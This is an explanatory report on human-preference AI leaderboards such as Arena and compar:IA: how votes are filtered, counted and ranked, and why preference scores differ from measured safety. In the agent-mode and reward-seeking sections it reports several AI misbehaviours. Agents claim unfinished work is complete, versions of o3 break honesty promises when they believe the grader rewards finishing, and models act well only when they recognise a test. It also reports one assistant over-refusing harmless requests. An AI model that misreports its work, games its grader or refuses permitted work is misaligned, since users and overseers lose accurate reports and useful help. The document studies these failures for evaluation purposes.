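A visitor accepts terms of use that allow the site to publish the data, then types a prompt. The site draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie or press "both are bad". An undecided visitor can keep talking to both models before voting. Few did so in the early data, where conversations averaged 1.3 turns, compared with a median of six on HUMAINE. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

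The vote must then pass several filters. One discards conversations that contain the name of a model or a company, because a visitor could ask "Who made you?" and vote for a favourite. Another flags unsafe content, which made up about 3% of requests in the 2024 paper. Under its policy, LMArena also checks for automated traffic, limits daily votes from one internet address, and thins out the most frequently repeated prompts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists later additions, including a filter from September 2025 for users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

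Chiang and colleagues had described an early version of that last filter. It compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models. One vote for the weaker model means little, but a long run of unlikely votes suggests that the user isn't reading the answers. They tried it on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 suspect users and one ordinary user.

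The Bradley–Terry calculation includes the votes that remain after filtering but not the visitors' reasons for them, so a vote for the more accurate answer counts the same as a vote for the funnier one.

Many visitors use the site to chat with a model they have picked. Arena turns 10% of these sessions into a comparison between two randomly drawn models, and since May 2026 the resulting votes have counted towards the ranking. These votes come in the middle of real conversations, where prompts are longer, harder and more often about programming. Voters in these comparisons also showed two new biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation so that the estimated advantage no longer counts towards a model's score.

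### How ties count

Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. This greatly affects the leads between models, because more than a third of the votes in its data have been ties. Suppose that in 100 votes, A wins 40, B wins 25 and 35 are ties. If ties count as half-wins, A has 57.5% of the points and leads by 53 points on the Arena scale. If ties are excluded, A has 40 wins out of 65 and leads by 82.

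Counting a tie as half a win is reasonable if a tie means that the voter would otherwise have picked at random. But a small gap between two models can then arise either because each often wins on different prompts or because voters rarely see any difference between them. HUMAINE's formula distinguishes these cases by estimating the tie rate separately.

The votes from ordinary chats contain no ties. Visitors who can't choose may skip, and Arena drops the skipped comparisons. If the 35 undecided voters in the example all skipped, A's lead would be 82 points. A growing share of votes from ordinary chats could therefore widen the gaps between models slightly, even if people's opinions stayed the same.

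### Which models meet

Showing every pair equally often would waste votes on foregone conclusions. Under the rule in the 2024 paper, the chance of showing a pair was proportional to the amount by which one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about it:

P(pair) ∝ √(σ² / n) − √(σ² / (n + 1))

Here *n* is the number of votes the pair already has and σ² measures how much its results vary. If two pairs vary equally, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400. In a simulation, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the overall scores that the site publishes, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

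By May 2025 the site was using weights to set how often it sampled each model. A new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, models in the top ten had a weight of 3, and most others had a weight of 1. Arena (2026) now describes sampling as typically uniform, with a higher rate for new and leading models. The calculation corrects for these differences by weighting the votes, so if one pair appears four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much.

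Arena's policy states that scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling rates. I would accept that only for the choice of pairs.

The weights can't correct for who was using the site, or what they were asking, while a model was receiving votes. In August 2025, a Google image model nicknamed "nano-banana" drew many users who wanted images, and Arena had to filter out image requests they had sent to models that couldn't generate them. A model that receives most of its votes in such a week is judged on different prompts from rivals whose votes go back a year.

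Uneven vote counts may also make rankings less accurate. University of Michigan researchers found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and that a newer model could look stronger than it was (*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, 2025). They got more consistent results from Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports.

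### When a new model appears

Under the 2025 policy, a model joined the public ranking after 3,000 votes, or sooner if its margin of error was small enough to distinguish it from the models ranked next to it. It also had to be publicly available through downloadable weights, a programming interface or an app. Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score "preliminary" until it receives enough votes after release.

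Some models' early scores change more than others as votes accumulate. Claude Fable 5.1 entered the text ranking in early September 2026 at 1504 ±11, with 2,906 votes, and was at 1502 ±5 in late November, with 22,920 votes. GPT-6 Astra entered the web-development ranking the same week at 1797 ±24, with 1,199 votes, but by late November it had dropped to 1764 ±8, below the bottom of its first interval. Part of that drop may reflect a shift in the whole scale, since Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost 16 points in the same ranking over the same period. Still, a model that enters in first place with about a thousand votes probably owes some of its score to luck.

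### The ranking in late November 2026

The table lists the top ten models for text in the week of 23–29 November, as reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column is calculated from the rounded scores and margins.

| Model | Developer | Score | Votes | Best rank the margins allow |
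|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 3 |
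| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 4 |

Chatbot Arena used to publish the number in the last column as the model's rank, which is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval (1517 to 1537) overlaps Muse Wonder's (1506 to 1518), so the old rule would have put both in first place, along with the two models between them. Claude Opus 5.5 would have ranked third because its interval ends at 1513, below the start of two other models' intervals.

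Arena now gives each model its own rank and a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow. The figures in the table imply a spread of 1 to 4 for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The new format is easier to read, but it also makes it easier to quote "first place" without the spread.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by seven points, which means that it should win about 51% of votes between the two. If their margins of error are independent, the margin on the difference is about 11 points, so Carbon could be anywhere from 18 points ahead to 4 behind. Carbon's own margin of error is unlikely to shrink soon. Its vote count fell from 4,262, as listed by IT之家, to 4,255 a week later, which suggests that visitors were no longer seeing the model and that filters had removed a few old votes.

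The gap at the top was even smaller in early September, when IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ±5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ±4. If voters compared only these two models and never declared a tie, a two-point gap would need about 116,000 votes to exceed the usual 95% margin of error, and a seven-point gap would need about 9,500. By late November Claude Fable 5 was in sixth place, below newer models, although its score had fallen by only three points.

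Only 26 points separate the first model from the tenth, so the first should win about 54% of votes between them. For most users, price or speed is probably a better reason than rank to choose one of these models over another.

### The 2024 validation

Chiang and colleagues, the organisers of Chatbot Arena, tested whether visitors' prompts and votes were good enough to support a ranking. The models in these tests are now very old, but the tests remain the organisers' fullest published defence of the method.

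Software grouped Chatbot Arena users' prompts by meaning into 600 clusters, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions. The largest cluster held only about 1% of the prompts. This is good evidence that the site was not measuring one narrow skill.

Differences between models were much clearer on some subjects than on others. The researchers took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had another version of GPT-4 compare the answers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model from Meta. The judge may have favoured answers from a closely related model. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% (16 of 30) on film recommendations. A site whose visitors mostly wanted film recommendations would have scored the two models as almost equal.

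The second test compared the crowd's votes with expert judgments. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, judged a sample of 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models without knowing which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The crowd agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and the experts' own disagreements mainly to prompts with no right answer.

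Those percentages are less impressive when compared with the level expected by chance, which is high here because almost everyone usually voted for GPT-4 Turbo, the much stronger model. The paper gives each group's win rates, which allow a rough correction for chance if every verdict is counted as a win for one of the two models.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
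|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

The sample is small and ties would change the figures, so the individual kappas are not very reliable. Together, they suggest that a single vote is only weak evidence of which answer a careful reader would prefer.

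A ranking can still be accurate when single votes are unreliable, as long as the errors cancel out over thousands of votes, and here the results are more encouraging. The crowd preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81.2% of comparisons, and the two experts did so in 89.4% and 86.9%. The crowd picked the same winner by a smaller margin, which is what careless voting would produce. On the Arena scale, its votes imply a lead of about 254 points, while the experts' imply 370 and 329. These models are so unequal that even a lot of random error would not change their order. The test is much weaker evidence about the top of the current ranking, where the gaps are only a few points and a slight bias shared among voters could reverse them.

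The researchers expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and they doubted that prompts typed into a chat page would represent professional or specialised use. LMArena is more hopeful in its later policy, where it expects an open site to attract people who reflect the wider population of users. The researchers also acknowledged in the 2024 paper that they had measured only helpfulness, one of the three HHH criteria, and had overlooked safety, which they thought would need a parallel mechanism.

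### From one ranking to many

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 as a university research project, and its organisers announced it that May. It became a company called LMArena in April 2025 and changed its name to Arena in January 2026. According to its May 2025 policy, the site had collected over 3 million votes. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking alone covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026). Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes for the whole site.

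Arena now has separate rankings for web development, search, documents, and making or editing images and video. It also sorts text prompts by difficulty and occupation. An "Expert" ranking, added in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialised reasoning. Eight other rankings cover fields such as medicine, law and business.

The separate rankings can differ sharply. In late November 2026, OpenAI had no model in the top 15 for text but four in the top ten for web development. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth for text and first for web development, with 1822 points. The gaps between models were also wider for web development. First and tenth place were 77 points apart, which means the first-place model would be expected to win about 61% of votes against the tenth. Voters can see whether a web page works, which may make the better answer more obvious. Scores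 from different rankings are not comparable, so 1822 for web development is not a better result than 1527 for text.

### Agent mode

Pairwise voting suits short answers. It works less well for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, because few visitors would check two finished software projects in order to vote once. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents that uses no pairwise votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. At launch it combined five measures:

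- Confirmed success: whether the user finally marked the task as a success or a failure.
- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages contained more of one than the other.
- Steerability: whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out.
- Bash recovery: how quickly the agent recovered from an error on the command line.
- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

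For each measure, Arena takes the average result of a model's sessions and subtracts the average across all models. If users confirmed success in 60% of one model's tasks and the overall average was 50%, that model's score would be 10 percentage points. Because models are assigned at random, such a difference is unlikely to come from one model getting easier tasks. The headline figure, "net improvement", averages the measures. In one week before the launch, Arena collected data on 160,480 tasks, most often writing code.

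Much of this ranking still reflects human approval, because the first three measures depend on the user's reaction and only the last two come from the agent's surroundings. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement of 27.44%. Its largest listed margin by far was 68.66%, on praise versus complaint, compared with 22.91% on confirmed success. Even "confirmed success" means only that the user pressed the approve button. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who doesn't notice may well approve it.

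Arena has already had to fix some of the measures. It at first measured steerability only by what happened after a correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Since September 2026 the measure has covered every turn that Arena can judge. In October Arena replaced bash recovery with a count of command-line failures, because a model that never failed earned no credit under the old measure. Arena now uses a language model to determine what counts as a failure.

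That month Arena also introduced an Alignment Index to detect unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. The index suggests that the organisers don't expect preference votes to catch these failures.

### compar:IA, a public platform

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital affairs directorate opened the voting site compar:IA to the public in October 2024. They wanted more French-language data for training models, and the site's ranking is a by-product of collecting users' preferences. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) point out in *compar:IA* that French made up only 0.16% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2, and that large collections of human preferences are rare outside English.

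Voting works much as it does on Arena, and the first version of the site used Chatbot Arena's code. A visitor types a prompt or picks one of the site's suggestions, which account for fewer than 6% of queries. Two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can react to individual messages, vote on the whole conversation, or do both. The site then reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer used. The estimate comes too late to influence that vote, but it may affect how a returning visitor thinks about long answers.

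Users don't need an account and aren't paid. By 7 February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. Before publishing the data, the team uses a language model to find and remove conversations that appear to contain personal information, about 5% of the total. Arena's owners can sell this kind of data, whereas the public body behind this site releases it for free under an open licence. However, developers may not train on the answers of some models.

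The leaderboard followed in November 2025, in collaboration with PEReN, a French state office for digital regulation. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, updates weekly, and counts reactions to single messages as well as votes on conversations. Termignon and colleagues warn that the results depend on which prompts people write, who visits and who chooses to vote. They call the ranking "indicative rather than definitive" and describe its role as mainly exploratory and educational.

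Schools are the clearest example of the problem. Science, technology and education make up about 32% of the subjects people raise, which the compar:IA team thinks may reflect heavy use in teaching. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use the site through the course in 2026. If many of them vote, the ranking could reflect French pupils' preferences, and without accounts the team would struggle to separate their votes from everyone else's.

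## The argument that preferred answers are not the same as aligned behaviour

A preference score measures which answers people liked better. Treating it as an alignment score assumes that a model whose answers people like also behaves as they would want. Critics dispute this assumption on several largely independent grounds, so answering one objection may not answer the others.

The best-known technical statement of this argument is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023). They write about training, but a benchmark built on the same kind of judgement has many of the same weaknesses. They call a problem "tractable" if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and "fundamental" if solving it would take something other than RLHF, though they admit that the distinction is not sharp.

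In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue on philosophical grounds that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They think an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. People's ratings would then be evidence about the standards.

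### The rater sees only the answer

A rater usually can't see how a model arrived at its answer. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, judging its attempts from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because raters couldn't distinguish that from a real grasp. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, and a second camera might have solved it.

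With text, it is less obvious what could serve as the second camera, a separate view of what the model did. If a coding assistant reports that it has run the tests, the user reads the same sentence whether or not it did. One option is to show raters the model's written reasoning, but they may disagree about what it shows. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) had seven graduate students predict from such reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. Those who had first studied labelled examples agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.29, compared with 0.50 for those who had not.

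### Models that learn what the grader wants

The hidden process behind a model's behaviour matters most if the model behaves well only because it expects a reward. Such a model acts exactly like one that shares the developer's aims, as long as its grader rewards what the developer intends. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguished reward-seeking from shared aims by changing what a model believed about its grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

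Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers used training documents because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may disbelieve the information or realise it is being tested.

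They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capability. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In both conditions, the late version mostly did the opposite of what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted.

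The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as a preference for double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training progressed. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, its behaviour changed comparatively little.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the grader was automated, so the experiment is not evidence that any released chatbot tries to please Arena's voters. But it does show that training can produce a model whose honesty depends heavily on what it predicts will be rewarded. If voters reward honesty, that model could get the same score as one that would be honest regardless of reward.

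### Raters cannot reward what they cannot check

Even a rater who sees everything relevant may not be able to judge it. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Other research found that people overlooked security flaws introduced by AI coding assistants. Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental and expect it to be worst when a model is more capable than the people judging it.

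Two web pages can look and work almost the same even though one would let an attacker read the customer database. Most voters will rate them equally, and if the insecure page has nicer colours, it will probably win. Collecting more votes would only give a more precise measure of how much voters prefer its colours.

Test sets with checked answers, such as RewardBench 2, have since resolved part of this objection. But when an answer can be checked, a human vote adds little information about whether it is correct. The problem remains for the open-ended requests that preference benchmarks were created to cover.

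### Harm to people who are not voting

A restaurant owner who asks for twenty fake customer reviews will probably prefer the model that writes convincing ones, but the diners misled by those reviews don't get to vote. Recruiting more restaurant owners wouldn't fix this bias, because it comes from asking only the people who benefit.

Tan and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "preference". *Welfare preferences* concern what is good for oneself. *All-things-considered preferences* also take in moral and social reasons. *Elicited preferences* are what people express when a researcher asks them a particular question. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up these replies may fairly measure users' immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out the copyright holders' legal and moral claims. As one remedy, the paper considers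 giving a veto to the people whose rights are at stake.

A voting site that asks only which answer is better leaves each visitor to decide whether other people's interests count. Many voters would still reject an answer that helped with an obvious crime.

### Rare failures hardly move an average

Suppose two models are identical except that one sometimes gives dangerous advice. Suppose also that voters always notice the dangerous advice and vote against it, all other comparisons are coin flips, and there are no ties. These assumptions favour the benchmark. The last column gives the number of direct comparisons needed before the gap exceeds the usual 95% margin of error.

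| Dangerous answers | Win rate against the safe model | Gap on the Arena scale | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 35 points | about 380 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.5% | 3.5 points | about 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.95% | 0.35 points | about 3.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.995% | 0.035 points | about 384 million |

If a model that normally wins half its comparisons gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, its win rate falls by only 0.005 percentage points, even if it loses every comparison where it gives that advice. Detecting this drop would take more than four times the 82 million votes that Arena reports for its whole site. But if people asked the model 100 million questions a day, it would give dangerous advice 10,000 times a day.

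Slightly friendlier wording could easily hide the loss. If it turned one comparison in 1,000 from an even chance into a certain win, the model would gain ten times as much as it loses through its dangerous answers.

Averaging over ordinary prompts can hide rare failures that a targeted test can find. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 answers, always in reply to questions about mixing medicines, which make up 1 in 1,000 prompts. It then fails on one in ten of those questions, and a tester who asks 100 of them should see about ten failures. If the failures are scattered at random, testing is much harder, because a tester would need about 30,000 answers without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

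Open voting can't direct visitors to ask risky questions. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found that about 30% concerned programming and software development. Votes on programming prompts can expose bad code, but they contain little information about how a model responds to someone in a medical emergency.

### What people prefer and what is good for them

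Someone who has just written an angry resignation letter may prefer the assistant that polishes it to the one that suggests waiting until morning. A week later, they may wish they had waited. The vote records the first opinion, because people vote soon after reading the answers, before they know how the advice worked out.

One response is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. Tan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works when someone's wishes change because they learn something, but it gives an assistant no guidance when the person's values change or when a preference has adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment, because the later preference may be no better informed than the earlier one.

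*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the objection further by arguing that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI systems. If so, an assistant could raise its approval either by serving its users better or by changing what they want, and a measure of satisfaction would not distinguish between the two. Asking voters again after a month would reveal some regrets, but not a change in taste that the assistant had caused.

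### Preference rank compared with measured safety

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides useful evidence on how far preference and safety diverge. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, which removed many of the usual differences between competitors. Visitors at a conference and online then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which was which. The agents' instructions did not mention safety, but the researchers ran four safety tests on each assistant. Each agent then received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it, after which the researchers repeated the votes and the tests.

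The table gives rank correlations between the assistants' ratings before style control and their safety results, calculated from the published scores. A value of +1 means voters ranked the assistants in order of safety, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. With only ten assistants, values between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance.

| Test | What counts as a good result | First round | After training on the votes |
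|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Not relying on social stereotypes | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT | Giving no useful help with harmful requests | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| MASK | Staying honest under pressure to lie | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| FORTRESS | Low risk in response to adversarial prompts | −0.54 | −0.36 |

Only one of the eight correlations is clearly different from zero, and it disappeared in the second round. By contrast, the first-round ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with WildBench, which uses a language model to grade ordinary chat answers. The votes closely matched conversational quality but predicted safety poorly. The ratings are based on only 795 and 1,096 votes, so a larger study might find weak relationships.

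The assistant trained by the MiniMax M3.1 Flash agent gained 68 rating points (with style control) relative to a fixed reference model after the agent studied the votes. Its harmful-help score on StrongREJECT rose from 2.6 to 24.5, although its honesty score also improved. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points, and its harmful-help score fell from 12.2 to 1.2. Pursuing votes doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, but the developer couldn't have told from the rise in rating in either case whether safety had improved or worsened.

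Preference was also a poor guide to safety among medical experts, who should be better qualified to judge it than the voters in RSI Arena. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also graded answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness and accuracy, with negative grades for clinically meaningful failures. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, and the second most preferred in 7.2%. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, the rank correlation between preference and a low failure rate is close to zero.

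That comparison between models is weak evidence because they didn't all face the same tasks. Some models had to interpret heart traces, a task on which 89.9% of all answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with only 0.5% in endocrinology.

The individual votes are more informative, since the same clinician graded both answers to a question. In about 5,200 fully graded comparisons, the clinician chose the safer answer 54.0% of the time and the more harmful one only 4.0% of the time. The two answers were equally safe in the remaining 42.0%. These results support the use of preference votes more than the paper's title suggests. Choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is not a mistake, and clinicians who noticed a difference in safety usually voted for the safer answer. However, some may have graded an answer more generously because they already liked it, and the grades don't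 account for dangers that the clinician missed.

The mean grades did not show how often the models failed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar mean grades for harmlessness (0.87 and 0.92), but GPT-5 failed twice as often (14.5% against 7.2%).

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of human ratings can reply that many of these objections apply to asking one vague question, "which answer is better?", and that researchers can ask better ones. Tan and colleagues concede much of this, noting that raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness or truthfulness, so their ratings already reflect more than personal taste. Casper and colleagues complained in 2023 that nobody had published research on how raters' instructions affect the results. *Safe RLHF* partly filled that gap later that year with its finding that asking separate questions raises agreement.

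Separate ratings can also correct a ranking. Elhassan and colleagues reversed each vote in which a clinician had preferred an answer but graded it lower on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley–Terry scores. This noticeably changed the order of the models. An open voting site can't make this correction unless it asks visitors for the extra grades.

Asking raters better questions helps only if the conversations give them something relevant to judge. HUMAINE asked separately about trust, ethics and safety, and 65% of those comparisons were ties. Using expert raters, or giving raters aids such as search tools or a second model that points out errors, should help catch mistakes that a rater could recognise in principle. But an expert who sees only the finished answer knows no more about the model's motives than anyone else, and a rater who relies on an AI assistant has to know when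 to trust it.

A different reply is that helpfulness is part of alignment, so a full assessment should include what preference scores measure. The HHH definition includes helpfulness, and so does Tan and colleagues' account of a good assistant. Safety tests alone can give a high score to a useless model. In RSI Arena's first round, the assistant with the lowest risk on FORTRESS also refused 22.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's own version of the model. Voters can mark down refusals like these, and some of the agents used the votes to find and reduce them.

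Helpfulness and safety are also compatible. NVIDIA's version ranked first in voter preference before style control was applied, and it refused 99% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. This reply seems right, but it supports a narrower claim than the one critics dispute. A high preference score is evidence of one part of alignment, but the other parts need separate evidence.

Defenders can also point out that direct tests of behaviour depend on human judgement too. People chose StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests and wrote the rules for scoring the replies, and in RSI Arena a language model applied those rules. Different choices can produce different rankings. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under several combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but those in the middle, where a buyer is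 most likely to need help choosing, moved around.

Some safety tests may not measure safety specifically. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that results on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined, including tests of alignment and truthfulness, correlated closely with general capability. A more capable model could therefore look safer without any specific improvement in safety. Højmark and colleagues add that a model that recognises a test can behave well because it is being tested, so reward-seeking is as much a problem for direct tests as for preference votes.

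These problems are serious enough that we can't treat any safety benchmark as the correct standard for judging voters' choices. Direct tests still have some practical advantages. They can focus on situations that ordinary users rarely create, and they can measure how often a model fails instead of how often people prefer it. Their standards are also easier to dispute, because a critic can read the scoring rules and object to a particular one, whereas a preference vote comes without a reason.

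## What human ratings cost, and the case for model judges

Better questions, expert raters and longer conversations could all make preference ratings more informative, but they all take more of people's time. When raters are recruited, paying for that time is most of the cost. A model judge can compare two answers in seconds for a cent or two.

### What one comparison costs

Petrova and colleagues paid HUMAINE's participants £9 an hour. A typical task took about 15 minutes, from choosing a topic to answering five questions about the two models, so each comparison cost about £2.25 in pay. The published data contain 23,978 comparisons with five judgements each, or 119,890 judgements in total. At that rate, pay for the whole study came to about £54,000, excluding recruitment fees, the pilot study, staff time and the use of the models.

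Every new model needs its own ratings. On average, each of HUMAINE's 28 models took part in about 1,700 comparisons. Giving one more model the same number would cost about £3,900.

Screening raters and checking their work raise the price of each usable rating. The *Safe RLHF* team kept only about a third of its candidates and went on inspecting their work. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) gave candidates a listening test for *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages. They asked those who passed to justify a second set of choices, and trained the successful ones before they rated anything. Collecting three votes on a pair also costs three times as much as collecting one.

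Experts cost far more than members of the public. Mercor hires professionals to help train and grade AI models. According to Fortune (2026), its advertised rates ran from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and it claimed an average of $86 on its website. An undated Mercor listing, *Expert Model Trainer*, offered $50 to $140. Fortune reports that much of the work is grading a model's attempt at a task, such as a legal brief, against a detailed rubric. Demand for such work is strong. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg put the annualised revenue of Handshake, a competitor, at nearly $1 billion.

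Experts also take longer, because they have more to read. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared finished documents without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At Mercor's average rate, one comparison on each of the 220 tasks in the public set would cost at least $19,000. The resulting win rate would still have a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points.

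### How many comparisons a result needs

The number of votes needed to distinguish a win rate from an even 50% is roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the distance from 50% and 1.96 comes from the usual 95% interval. For a win rate of 52%, d is 0.02 and n is about 2,400. Because d is squared, halving the gap between two models quadruples the bill.

| Win rate | Gap on the Arena scale | Votes needed | Pay at £2.25 a vote | Pay at $86 a vote |
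|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | 96 | £216 | $8,300 |
| 55% | 35 points | 384 | £860 | $33,000 |
| 52% | 14 points | 2,401 | £5,400 | $206,000 |
| 51% | 7 points | 9,604 | £21,600 | $826,000 |

A shorter task would help, of course. If raters needed only ten minutes, the 52% result would cost £3,600.

Even these figures are a little optimistic. If the true win rate is 52%, the observed rate will fall below 52% about half the time, and the interval around it will then include 50%. A team that wants an 80% chance of an interval that excludes 50% needs about 4,900 votes, or £11,000 at HUMAINE's rate.

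### Sharing votes between models

A ranking of 28 models contains 378 pairs. Collecting 2,400 votes on each pair would take about 907,000 comparisons and cost £2 million. Nobody does this, because the Bradley–Terry model uses votes on one pair to help estimate preferences between others.

The saving is easy to estimate when the models are about equally strong and each pair gets the same number of votes, n. The direct votes on A and B count in full. Each of the other 26 models provides an indirect route from A to B, and because a route has two steps, each with its own error, it is worth only half as much as direct votes. The comparison between A and B is therefore as precise as if it had

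n × (1 + 26/2) = 14n

direct votes. About 170 votes per pair would then be enough, or 65,000 in total, and pay would fall from £2 million to about £146,000. More generally, the total grows in proportion to the number of models rather than the number of pairs. The saving depends on the formula being right, however, so it is less dependable for versions of the same model.

Adaptive pairing saves more votes by avoiding lopsided contests. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one model wins. This value is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 for a 90-to-10 contest, so a vote on the lopsided contest gives about a third as much information. HUMAINE ran a separate adaptive tournament for each of its 22 demographic groups, which directed each group's votes to the contests whose results were still uncertain. The gain can be modest, as it was for overall scores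 in the Chatbot Arena simulation.

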